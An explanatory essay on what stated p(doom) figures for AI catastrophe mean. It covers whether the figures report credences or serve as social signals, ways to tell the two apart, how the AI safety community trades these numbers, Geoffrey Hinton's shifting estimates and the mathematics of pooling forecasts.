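# Stated p(doom) figures: reports of belief or social signals?

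## What p(doom) means and what a stated figure can do

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. AI researchers ask one another for the number, interviewers ask company executives for it, and the answers appear together in lists. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes p(doom) as a "best guess" and warns that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

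The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write the term down, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Tyler used it to mean doom from any cause and gave no estimate, but asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. Tyler suggested that one reason was attention-seeking, and gave the example of the astronomer Martin Rees, who had drawn notice by putting a probability of 0.5 in a book. The term's first known use therefore already came with the suspicion that these numbers serve the people who give them. The term stayed mostly within a small community until 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and well-known researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI.

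Published figures now span almost the whole scale. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, gave less than 0.01 per cent in 2024, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99 per cent. Scribner lists Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, Elon Musk at around 20, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now writes AI forecasts, has said 70 to 80, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has said above 95.

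The lowest and highest p(doom) figures are further apart than the percentages suggest. LeCun's figure amounts to odds of less than 1 to 9,999, and Yampolskiy's to odds of 9,999 to 1. By the rules of probability, moving a person from LeCun's figure to Yampolskiy's would take evidence about a hundred million times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. It is hard to see how two people who read much the same research could disagree that much about a single question, and often people who give these figures are answering different questions.

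### How the number moves with the question

Some speakers use "doom" to mean that every human dies. Others include the collapse of civilisation, or a future in which people survive but can't take back control from AI systems. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (quoted under King's *Stop talking about p(doom)*, 2024), which is broader than extinction.

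Speakers also differ on the deadline and on what they assume. King lists several possibilities: death from AI within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can), or soon after somebody builds superintelligence (AI far beyond any human). Each version involves its own dispute, such as whether today's language models can lead to general intelligence at all, or how hard it is to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend.

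The example of an invented engineer, Mara, shows how much this matters. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2035 and an 80 per cent chance by 2100. If somebody does build it, she puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, of a permanent loss of human control (extinction included) at 25 per cent, and of any very bad outcome at 50 per cent, which for her also includes a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent. To keep the sums simple, the example assumes that she sees no such danger from weaker systems and expects any disaster to follow quickly. Combining these figures gives nine answers to "What's your p(doom)?"

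| Event | If someone builds superintelligence | By 2100 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Loss of control, including extinction | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Any very bad outcome | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Mara can honestly say 2 per cent on Monday and 50 per cent on Tuesday without having changed her mind, if the two figures are answers to different questions. Real figures differ in this way too. In autumn 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, gave 50 per cent if somebody creates superintelligence. That same autumn the software engineer known as 15 gave less than 1 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100. The two surely disagree, but nobody can tell how much from these figures.

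Similarly, people who expect the same outcomes can state very different figures. A commenter on King's post imagines Alice, who says 90 per cent, and Bob, who says 5. Both think it very likely that humans will lose control to AI and unlikely that AI will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of control as doom, while Bob accepts it for the sake of progress and counts only human extinction. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humanity to stay in charge.

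People usually leave two further assumptions unstated. Some give the risk if the world carries on as it is, while others allow for governments and companies becoming alarmed and slowing down. Some give the number their own reasoning leads to, while others adjust it towards what other informed people think.

### Credence, coherence and calibration

The simplest reading of a stated p(doom) is that it reports a credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the two rules that most philosophers who work with credences accept.

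The first is coherence, which means that a person's credences must follow the rules of probability. No credence may be negative. Credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 1, and the credence in any claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. Mara's table meets this standard, since she never rates extinction as more likely than a loss of control that includes it. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial is incoherent, and would think it fair to buy two bets that together lose $5 whatever happens (a "Dutch book").

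Under the second rule, a person who gets new evidence should set the probability of every possibility it excludes to zero, then scale up the remaining probabilities in proportion until they add up to 1 again.

Neither rule determines a correct p(doom). Some subjective Bayesians allow any starting credences that cohere, and by that standard LeCun and Yampolskiy could both be faultless. Other Bayesians want more, such as starting without bias between possibilities, but they have not agreed on what that requires.

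Calibration is the check against the world. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for her other numbers. It takes many forecasts to see this, so one figure about one unrepeatable event is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated. What people can examine is the speaker's record on other questions. (Scoring rules, which are formulas for grading forecasts, face the extra difficulty that nobody will be around to grade an extinction.)

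### Saying a number and what the speaker does by saying it

All of this assumes that someone who says "20 per cent" is trying to report a belief. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher J. L. Austin objected to treating every sentence that looks like a statement as an attempt to record facts. His student John Searle developed the point into a theory of speech acts, the things people do in speaking, such as asserting, promising, warning and ordering.

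Speech act theory separates the content of an utterance from its force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future." The content is clear, but a listener can't tell from the words alone whether they have the force of a prediction, an order or a threat.

Many speech acts have a sincerity condition, meaning that they express a state of mind and the speaker is sincere only if she is in it. A promise expresses an intention. An assertion expresses a belief, which is why it sounds absurd to say "It's snowing, but I don't believe that it is." A promise or assertion made insincerely is still a promise or assertion. If Mara states her p(doom) by asserting that there is a 20 per cent chance of losing control by 2100, she is sincere only if her credence is somewhere near 0.2.

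A conjecture is a weaker speech act than an assertion. Listeners can reasonably ask "How do you know?" of someone who asserts something, but not of someone who conjectures, because that person never claimed to know. Many p(doom) figures are probably conjectures that listeners take for assertions.

Suppose Mara says "twenty per cent" six times in one week, always about the chance that humans lose control of AI by 2100. When she says it to a colleague who collects forecasts, she is reporting a credence.

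Someone at a party full of AI safety researchers might state her p(doom) partly to show that she has thought about the subject and belongs to the group. Stating the figure is then a signal, meaning an act that gives an audience information about the person who performs it. King calls the term "p(doom)" a shibboleth, a usage that distinguishes insiders from outsiders, and thinks many people give high figures as a sign of belonging. King offers this as speculation based on many arguments on Twitter, so it is a firsthand impression and doesn't measure how common the practice is. A very low figure can also signal membership among people who find the whole subject silly.

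On Wednesday Mara is bargaining with her employer over the safety budget, and she gives a p(doom) of twenty per cent as her opening position. She might have said forty if she had wanted a bigger budget, and the executive has just as much reason to say two. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because neither speaker loses anything by making them or is bound by them afterwards.

On Thursday she testifies to legislators and wants to persuade them. In Austin's scheme, persuading is an effect that speakers aim at by asserting or warning. It is not a separate speech act, since nobody can persuade an audience just by saying "I hereby persuade you." King, who wants more people to take the risk seriously, thinks stating a number doesn't persuade people, because most find explicit probabilities odd, and attaching one to an odd claim makes both easier to dismiss.

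That evening, after a bad day, she gives her brother the figure over the phone to express concern. She would have said thirty as readily as twenty. On Friday she tells a planning meeting, "Let's take twenty per cent," so that everyone's spreadsheets use the same assumption. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means taking something as given for a purpose. She could accept the figure this way even if her own credence were 0.05.

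The sincerity condition applies in full when she reports to her colleague. It hardly applies in the planning meeting, where everyone knows what she is doing, or on the phone, where she has to be sincere about her worry rather than the figure. Cases are harder when the setting leaves the force of a statement unclear. A podcast guest who says "twenty per cent" uses an ordinary indicative sentence, so most listeners will hear an assertion, but the guest may have meant something looser.

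A single statement can serve several of these purposes at once. "You're standing on my foot" is both a true remark and a demand to move. Mara's testimony may likewise be both an attempt to persuade and an accurate report of her credence.

A stated figure can also be a signal and still report a sincere belief, which people who dismiss p(doom) as mere signalling tend to miss. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser argues in *The Signaling Mind*, a book in progress, that some beliefs function mainly as signals, to others or to oneself, but are still "genuine beliefs". People treat others according to what they believe, and the rewards can shape what a person comes to believe. If Funkhouser is right, showing that a figure wins its speaker friends or funding does not show that the speaker is lying. It does give a reason to ask how the belief came about, since a sincere belief can rest on very little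 evidence.

### Observations that would tell the readings apart

Nobody can observe a speaker's credence directly, so the evidence has to come from whether and how the stated figure changes with circumstances. The question has to stay the same throughout, or Mara's nine honest answers will look as if she kept changing her position.

It helps to check whether a speaker's p(doom) changes with the audience. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, gives three marks of factual belief: people rely on it in every practical setting, they draw inferences from it even when imagining or supposing something else, and they tend to give it up when the evidence goes against it. (Van Leeuwen's "religious credence" is a different attitude, not a probability.) One of the paper's cases comes from Astuti and Harris's experiments among the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat their ancestors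 as real and powerful when there is a tomb to build or a dream to interpret, but describe death as total annihilation in other contexts. A speaker who says 20 per cent to colleagues and 2 per cent to investors, about the same event by the same date, would give similar grounds for doubting that the figures report a factual belief.

An easier check is to reword the question. If Mara's p(doom) is 20 per cent, she should put the chance that humanity keeps control through 2100 at 80 per cent. If she says 95, her 20 was not functioning as a credence. But people are clumsy with probabilities, so a small mismatch means little.

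Anonymity should remove the reason to signal to others or bargain, so a p(doom) figure that drops when nobody can trace it was probably meant for an audience. A figure that stays the same is harder to interpret. *Expressive Survey Responding* (Malka and Adelman, 2022) reviews research on Americans who give survey answers they do not believe because the answers flatter their party. On that account, the reward is the pleasure of giving the answer, which a person can enjoy in private, so an anonymous p(doom) figure may still be expressive.

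Researchers have tried to get around this by paying people for correct answers, which should reduce any exaggeration meant to make a point. In a study that PsyPost covers in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, a survey researcher named Graham paid for correct predictions about the economy, which nobody could yet look up, and found no evidence that respondents had been exaggerating. This is only one study on one topic, but it counts against assuming that any convenient belief must be insincere. Where payment does change answers, it may only have made people think harder. The method can't work for doom itself, because nobody could be paid after an extinction, but it could work for nearer events that a speaker's p(doom) depends on.

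New evidence should change a credence, at least sometimes. Westra (2023), in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, contrasts a girl who looks for her marble in the wrong place, but would change her mind as soon as she was shown the right one, with a conspiracy theorist who explains away whatever he is shown. A steady figure alone doesn't show whether someone would respond to evidence. In September 2026, after a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow had set off talk of doomsday, 15 wrote that a p(doom) of under 1 per cent had not changed much. That could be an attitude that no news would change, or a considered view on which this news had little bearing. 15 did give a reason a day later, writing that people will always find ways to intervene, however advanced AI becomes. It would help to know in advance what would raise 15's figure, or what would lower the figure of someone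 at 95 per cent.

Westra also observes that when someone departs from an ordinary factual belief, others conclude that they had misjudged what that person thought, but when the belief marks membership in the group, they accuse the person of disloyalty. Suppose a researcher halves her p(doom). Her colleagues are treating the number as an estimate if they ask what she read, and as a sign of group membership if they ask whose side she is on, regardless of how she thought of it herself.

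The remaining evidence is conduct, which many people would trust above anything said because they think belief guides action. Someone who sincerely says 20 per cent should be more willing than someone at 1 per cent to change jobs, give money or accept a bet at the right odds. But conduct is only a rough guide to belief. A person who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse a good bet on something she firmly believes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Mara may sensibly go on paying into a pension, since by her own figure she has four chances in five of living in a world where people are still in charge.

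## The figure exchanged within the AI safety community

In *The doom scale*, Nicole Levin describes a real party like Mara's, in a San Francisco mansion, where a researcher from a large AI company asked for Levin's "p-doom" as if asking about weekend plans. A product manager called Diana answered 35, added that the researcher was at around 60, and recited the numbers of Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Levin, who works at an AI start-up and had heard the question many times that year, settled on perhaps 20, "if only because I'm naturally an optimistic person".

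Levin compares the question to a remark about the weather. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, also puts small talk first among the things people want from forecasts. Forecasts also attract attention and build reputations, sometimes without coming true. Roger Babson, an early forecaster, had little luck predicting the economy with ideas borrowed from Newton, but did well by advertising his successes. A forecast can also protect the forecaster. Louis XI of France planned to execute his astrologer and first asked him when he would die, and the astrologer answered that his own death would come three days before the king's. Other forecasts help people make decisions. These need to be accurate, but accuracy may not be enough. A computer maker once forecast the total demand for computing power without asking whether customers would want it in mainframes or laptops.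 Harford asks whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI.

People now exchange figures well beyond parties. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, regularly asks guests for theirs, and public tables list well-known people's figures. In Manifold's *P(Doom)* market on Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, users staked play money on the next figure he would state in public. A range of up to 15 percentage points would count as its midpoint, so "10 to 25" would count as 17.5, and a wider range wouldn't count. The traders' expected answer was 37. Traders in a parallel Manifold market expected 40 from Yoshua Bengio, who had said 20 in July 2023.

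Traders in both markets are betting on what Shear or Bengio will say, so a trader who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe could still sensibly bet on 40 per cent. Traders are treating the figure as a fact about the person. The rules state that p(doom) has no standard definition and accept whatever framing the speaker chooses.

### The case that the figure is a badge

Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* introduced the practice of sharing p(doom) figures to a wide readership in December 2023. According to a summary by the news site Valuetainment, he reported that an inside joke among AI researchers had become a popular icebreaker. He compared p(doom) to a Rorschach test, in which people are supposed to reveal themselves by what they see in inkblots. Contxto's *Silicon Valley's New Metric* describes the figure both as a gauge of where someone stands and as a sign of having thought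 seriously about the subject.

Giving any p(doom) figure shows that the speaker knows the term, and the size of the figure separately indicates which camp the speaker is in. Isaac King's complaint that p(doom) is a shibboleth is mostly about the term. One commenter objected that believing that AI might well kill everyone marks people out far more strongly than using the term does. King replied that most people react to familiar phrases more than to ideas, so someone who sneers at "p(doom)" may listen to the same worry in ordinary words. King also thinks the term helps opponents treat "doomers" as a single group and dismiss them all as soon as one argues badly.

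The term "doomer" is vague. Rob Bensinger, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #41*, says half of people seem to take it to mean a p(doom) above 5 per cent, and the other half above 95 per cent. Someone at 20 or 40 per cent would then be a doomer to some listeners and a moderate to others.

Yudkowsky is a less expected critic, having stated one of the highest figures himself. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky complains of having spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up "AI timelines" (guesses about when advanced AI will arrive) at parties, only for them to start trading p(doom). The thread makes five objections:

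1. A useful figure would depend on what people do about the danger.
2. People with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how the world works.
3. Intuitions about the risk are rough, and forcing them into numbers may distort them.
4. Most people have never had the training in calibration that would make their number meaningful.
5. In practice the number works like "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think about the underlying questions without social pressure.

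Only the last objection is about signalling. The other four would apply even if everyone sincerely tried to report a credence, and the first is probably the most serious of them. Another critic on LessWrong, who calls p(doom) a "dumb meme", describes people whose figure is low because they expect humanity to become alarmed and slow down. Anyone who hears only the low figure may conclude that slowing down is unnecessary. The same critic points out that telling your wife there is an 8 per cent chance of divorce within five years may itself make divorce more likely.

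As for the fifth objection, a star sign is supposed to describe personality, not group membership. Levin attributed the figure of 20 to a sunny temperament, which fits Roose's inkblots better than King's shibboleth. If the figures reflect temperament, optimists should give lower ones than pessimists within every group, whereas if they show group membership, people in the same group should give similar figures whatever their temperament.

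Some people in the field won't play along. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, declined to give an interviewer a figure, having little confidence in any answer and thinking that the habit of demanding instant estimates makes them seem more important than they are. At a dinner given by the AI researcher Katja Grace in Berkeley, one guest put the risk well above 80 per cent, but the others were wary of committing themselves and deferred to Grace, who would only say between 10 and 90. A range that wide makes a poor badge, since it takes in nearly everybody in the room. (Declining to give a number may earn respect of its own among people who prize careful reasoning, so a refusal isn't proof that someone is indifferent to status.)

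### In defence of asking

The critic who calls p(doom) a dumb meme would rather ask people what has changed their minds, and explains why with an invented character called Gloomer, a born pessimist. Gloomer starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. He then learns of a promising safety technique, and his odds fall to 9 to 1. Asked for his p(doom), he says 90 per cent, which sounds like terrible news. But his odds of extinction have fallen by a factor of 11, which means he thinks the new evidence favours survival by 11 to 1. His listeners would learn more from that than from his 90 per cent.

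Shapira accepts part of this. If nearly everyone's figure lay between 10 and 90 per cent, he says, debating 30 against 70 would be a waste. But more than a third of his guests either reject the question or give a figure far outside that range, such as 0.1 per cent. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball much easier to follow once Tegmark had said above 90 per cent and Ball below 0.1. Shapira reckons that a guest's answer provides about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. His estimate is about right, since learning whether a guest belongs to a one-third minority provides 0.92 bits.

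This is a good defence of asking for a rough figure, but it doesn't justify comparing a 30 with a 40. It also doesn't settle what the rough figure reflects. Shapira thinks people's policy views often follow from their p(doom), but their policy views could also shape the p(doom) they give. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, gave a p(doom) of zero and, according to Valuetainment, explained it by the danger of government overreach. That danger is a reason to oppose regulation, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

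Other defenders think that asking for a number gets people to say what they would otherwise leave out to be polite. A commenter on the dumb-meme essay describes safety researchers who seem cheerful and never mention that they expect to die. If asked how high the risk is, they say "high", as a climate scientist might about climate change, but if asked for a p(doom) they usually say what they really think, sometimes after complaining about the question. Another commenter argues that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no clearer than "50 per cent". The critic replies that the first statement is obviously vague, whereas two people who both say 40 per cent may think they agree when they don't. Mowshowitz defends the term because it is catchy enough to get people thinking about a danger they would otherwise ignore.

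Much of this dispute would disappear if people asked a narrower question. The LessWrong post that reproduces Yudkowsky's thread recommends giving a range and separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. One commenter on the post, who works with such estimates constantly, thinks it would be "crazy" to discuss an AI takeover without ever saying how likely it is.

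### Asking about policy instead

Instead of asking for a p(doom) figure, Yudkowsky suggests asking, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Unlike someone who answers "60 per cent", a person who answers "a treaty banning large training runs" has said something about where they think the danger comes from.

Commenters raised several objections to Yudkowsky's question about the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. One asked whose policy he meant, since a treaty, an American regulation and a change of heart among laboratory staff are very different things. The same commenter asked why there should be a single policy when several partial ones might work together. Someone replied that several policies taken together are also a policy. Others objected that policies only lower the probability of extinction, so the question is incomplete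 until it specifies whether the remaining risk may be 10 per cent or 1 per cent. A defender answered that someone who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that a new hinge will work. Another commenter pointed out that predicting the future is much harder than fixing doors. It would have been hard, for example, to say in 1920 what minimum policy would keep Germany from invading France for 50 years.

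The objection about remaining risk seems the strongest, because anyone who says a policy is sufficient must have some acceptable p(doom) in mind. The new question also wouldn't do much to stop people using their answers as social signals. Someone who answers "a permanent global halt" shows which side they are on at least as clearly as someone who says "95 per cent". The commenter who asked whose policy it was thought the question might be useful for forming coalitions, which is a reason to expect people to use their answers to show which group they belong to.

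### How a belief can work as a badge

Yudkowsky described badges of this kind in his 2007 essay "Belief as Attire", long before p(doom) was popular. The essay distinguishes beliefs that govern what a person expects to happen from beliefs that a person wears, like a uniform, to belong. One example is the American habit of calling the September 11 hijackers cowards. The word is odd for people who chose to die, but it shows whose side the speaker is on, and calling them brave would sound like siding with the enemy. Loyalty to a group is a powerful emotion, so people can be passionate about a belief that has no effect on what they expect. By this account, someone could state a p(doom) of 60 per cent with real feeling without expecting the next twenty years to go badly.

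Eric Funkhouser thinks a belief that serves as a signal can still be genuine. In the 2017 paper "Beliefs as signals", Funkhouser adds that when a belief's function is to influence other people, it often doesn't matter whether the belief is true or well supported.

In "Socially adaptive belief", the philosopher Daniel Williams argues that people unconsciously form some beliefs because of how they expect others to reward or punish them for holding them. People could therefore acquire such beliefs without intending to deceive anyone. The social influence is strongest when being wrong would do the believer little harm. Someone who is wrong about whether a bus is coming may get run over, but one person's credence in an AI catastrophe has almost no effect on whether it happens, while colleagues may react to it every day. P(doom) fits that description well, whether a person's friends admire high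 figures or laugh at them. It fits less well for someone who gives up a career because of the number, since being wrong would harm that person.

Which of these accounts is right affects what the tests in the previous section can detect. If someone states a figure only as a social signal, it should change when the question is reworded or fail to match the speaker's predictions about nearer-term events. But if Williams is right about a particular speaker, the figure is a sincere credence. It could stay the same under anonymity and fit everything else the speaker believes, and the problem would be how the speaker arrived at it.

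### When a signal has to be costly

Saying "60 per cent" is easy at a party where everyone else is saying it, but it can still be a useful signal if people have little to gain by faking it. Supporters of the same football club can recognise each other by their scarves, even if the scarves are cheap, because hardly anyone wants to be mistaken for a supporter. If the club gave free drinks to anyone in a scarf, scarves would soon be a poor guide to who supports the club.

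When people do gain by faking a signal, it can stay informative if fakers lose more by sending it than everyone else does. The economist Michael Spence worked this out in 1973 for education, which employers can use to identify able people even if it teaches nothing, as long as able people find it easier. Suppose that acceptance by a group of safety researchers is worth 10 units to anyone, and that the group admits only people who have turned down a well-paid job building AI. Mara would have hated that job, so she loses only 6 units by refusing it. A pretender who would have loved it loses 15. Mara therefore refuses the job and the pretender takes it, so the group can tell them apart. If the pretender lost only 8 by refusing, both would refuse, and the group would learn nothing even though both had made a real sacrifice.

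Stating a p(doom) carries no fixed penalty of this sort, but it can hurt the speaker's standing with people who dislike the answer. In June 2023 Shear said the risk could be as high as 50 per cent. According to Valuetainment, when he took over at OpenAI that November he played down his concerns so that staff would not see him as a "doomer" who might hold back their work. A high figure repeated to those employees would have been better evidence of sincerity than the same figure given at Levin's party. Similarly, a low figure is more convincing when stated to a room of worried safety researchers.

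Outsiders often can't tell whether a statement hurt or helped the speaker. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw the post either as a blunder or as deliberate fear marketing before the company sold shares to the public. The post is more credible if it was a blunder that hurt his interests than if it was marketing that served them.

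A listener can also easily catch a pretender by asking "Why 60?", which is awkward to answer for someone who has picked up the number without thinking about the question. The answer shows whether a person has done the reading, though a well-read person may still be reciting the group's view.

### Why clustering settles so little

People who think p(doom) figures are social signals can point out that the figures seem to vary by social circle. Suppose a survey found that people who live and work among safety researchers mostly say more than 20 per cent, while people at firms that invest in AI mostly say less than 2. Signalling would explain this, but so would at least three other things. Safety researchers read the same papers and discuss the same experiments, so they may have drawn similar conclusions from them. People who already thought AI was dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety,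 and people who thought it harmless are more likely to invest in it. Members of each group may also defer to colleagues whose judgement they respect, which is often reasonable.

Deference can quickly produce a cluster. In the dumb-meme essay's example, people guess how many beans are in a jar. The first writes 1,000. The second, an expert, was going to write 5,000, but sees the first guess and cautiously writes 3,000. Their independent guesses would have averaged 3,000, but their written guesses average 2,000 because the first guess counted twice. This happens without either of them showing off, and the same thing could easily happen to p(doom) at a party where people recite famous figures before asking for yours.

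The cluster adds little evidence of signalling. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that signalling is at work, and expects clustering with a probability of 0.9 if it is and 0.8 if it is not. After seeing the cluster, the observer should raise the probability of signalling to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

Following people over time would provide better evidence. If self-selection explains the cluster, newcomers to AI safety should arrive with high figures. If they arrive with ordinary figures that rise over the next year, something about the group is changing them, either its arguments or its social influence. To find out which, researchers could give the group's best arguments to people with no social ties to it. If those readers' figures rose about as much as the newcomers' did, the arguments would be enough to explain the change. If their figures hardly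 rose, while those of newcomers who had read very little rose a lot, that would suggest deference or social reward.

To test whether people give similar figures because they defer to each other or because agreement is socially rewarded, researchers could ask each person for two figures, one based only on their own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account. People who defer should give varied answers to the first question and similar answers to the second, even when colleagues can see them. People who are protecting their standing have a reason to keep even their first answer close to the group's when colleagues can see it. Their first answers might vary more in private, unless the social rewards had already shaped what they believe.

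People who leave would be just as informative, and the test works equally well for people with low figures. When an investor with a p(doom) of 1 per cent takes a job at a safety organisation, or a safety researcher with one of 40 per cent joins an investment firm, they still know the arguments they knew before. If their figures drift towards those of their new colleagues, and they can't name anything they have learned that would account for the change, social influence is a likelier explanation than evidence.

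## Hinton and Christiano: researchers who qualify their own figures

Geoffrey Hinton has given two figures for the existential risk from AI, one from his own reasoning and one that allows for other people's views. Hinton helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In June 2024 he answered questions at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He found 10 to 20 per cent plausible after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

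Hinton's figure of above 50 per cent seems to have been what forecasters call an independent impression, and 10 to 20 per cent his all-things-considered view.

### Hinton's answers from 2023 to 2026

Hinton did not give a number at first. When a CBS interviewer asked him in late March 2023 about AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was "not inconceivable. That's all I'll say", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. He added that he worried about a political system in which everybody would need to be sensible. CBS News revisited the interview when he resigned that May, in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* (2023).

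After the METR session, he usually gave the lower figure. ZME Science reports that he answered "10% to 20%" on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024. He repeated it on CBS in 2025, this time about AI taking control from people. Fortune reports that he called it a wild guess and was more confident only that the chance lay between 1 and 99 per cent. He gave the same range on CNN in August 2026 and, as Scribner reports, said that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

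In September 2026 a presenter on the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether he believed there was a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, a figure that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had just posted. *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (The News International, 2026) quotes his reply: "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. But *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports him saying that it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1 per cent. He also said that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now expects it in perhaps 10 or less.

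So Hinton's number hardly changed while the period it covered got shorter. In October 2025, Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, cited his 10 to 20 per cent as the chance of extinction within three decades. If the risk were the same every year, 15 per cent over 30 years would mean about 5 per cent over the first ten. Hinton's estimate of the near-term risk would then have roughly doubled to 10 per cent over ten years, which is equivalent to 27 per cent over 30.

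But Hinton expects the danger to come with AI that is smarter than people, so a constant yearly risk is a poor model of his view. If he thinks nearly all the danger falls in the next decade, the older and newer figures are consistent. It is still a little odd that the total did not rise, since a shorter wait leaves less time to prepare. Perhaps he now repeats 10 to 20 per cent without working it out again, or perhaps his view shifted, but too little to take him outside such a wide range. His BBC answer doesn't show which is right, because the presenter supplied both the 10 per cent and the decade.

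### How pooling changes a figure

Nobody knows what calculation Hinton did at METR, if any, but a simple example shows how far deference can move an estimate. Suppose a researcher reaches 50 per cent on her own, and a colleague she respects says 5 per cent. If she gives the two figures equal weight, her estimate falls to 27.5 per cent.

She could instead average the log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds. Ada's odds are 1 to 1 and her colleague's are 1 to 19, so their log-odds are 0 and −2.94. The average is −1.47, which converts back to odds of about 0.23 to 1, or a probability of about 19 per cent.

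Adding more colleagues at 5 per cent lowers the result further. With plain averaging, two colleagues bring Ada down to 20 per cent and eight bring her down to 10. If she averages log-odds instead, one colleague brings her to 19 per cent and three bring her to 10. Someone at 50 per cent would therefore reach roughly Hinton's range by giving a handful of less worried colleagues' views the same weight as their own.

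The choice of pooling method matters most when somebody holds an extreme view. Yann LeCun put the risk below 0.01 per cent. Pooling that limit with Ada's 50 per cent gives about 25 per cent by a plain average and 1 per cent by log-odds. Because one very confident person can determine the log-odds result almost entirely, there is good reason to check whether that confidence is justified.

Plain averaging and averaging log-odds each have a mathematical advantage. Suppose Ada and her colleague both learn something twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe. Averaging log-odds gives the same answer whether they update before or after pooling, while plain averaging gives 38 per cent if they update first and 43 if they pool first. But with plain averaging, the results for separate outcomes add up to the result for the total. If Ada splits her 50 per cent into 40 for extinction and 10 for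 other disasters, and her colleague splits 5 into 4 and 1, the plain averages are 22 and 5.5, which add up to 27.5, the average of 50 and 5. The log-odds results are 14.3 and 3.2, which add up to 17.5 rather than the 18.7 that comes from pooling the totals.

Either method of averaging gives the wrong answer when people have different evidence. If two researchers both start at 1 per cent, and each makes an independent discovery that raises their figure to 10 per cent, the average is 10 per cent. But each discovery multiplied the odds by 11, so together they raise the odds from 1:99 to 121:99, a probability of 55 per cent. Averaging makes sense for p(doom) only to the extent that people have read the same research and interpret it differently.

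### Whether the lower figure is what Hinton believes

Other people's opinions are evidence, so they can change a person's credence just as reading a paper can. A doctor might read a scan as showing a 50 per cent chance of cancer, then learn that two equally skilled colleagues put it at 5 per cent. She can sincerely tell the patient 20 per cent, and she should use that figure to decide what to do next. On this view, Hinton's credence is 10 to 20 per cent, and the figure above 50 is only what he would think if he had never heard anyone else's opinion.

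Hinton's words at METR don't quite fit that. He said he "actually" thinks the risk is more than 50 per cent, and he gave other people's disagreement as a reason for not *saying* so. The doctor would not tell a friend over dinner that she actually thinks the chance is 50 per cent. Perhaps Hinton still believed the risk was above 50 per cent and gave 10 to 20 per cent as a fair summary of informed opinion. If so, anyone who heard him on Radio 4 and took that range for his own belief was mistaken, though he did state the higher figure openly in a recorded session.

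People speak loosely when they answer questions live, so one sentence can't decide between these readings. Nor does his conduct help much, since leaving Google and warning the public would make sense at 15 per cent as well as at 50. At least he lowered the figure. Someone who mainly wanted to frighten people would have used the higher number, which he had ready. (This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a moderate number may frighten people who would dismiss a high one.)

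### What happens when everyone defers

*Will AI end everything*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, set aside other people's views and how to factor them in, and encouraged the audience to make their own guess. That advice makes more sense once people start combining estimates that already incorporate other people's estimates.

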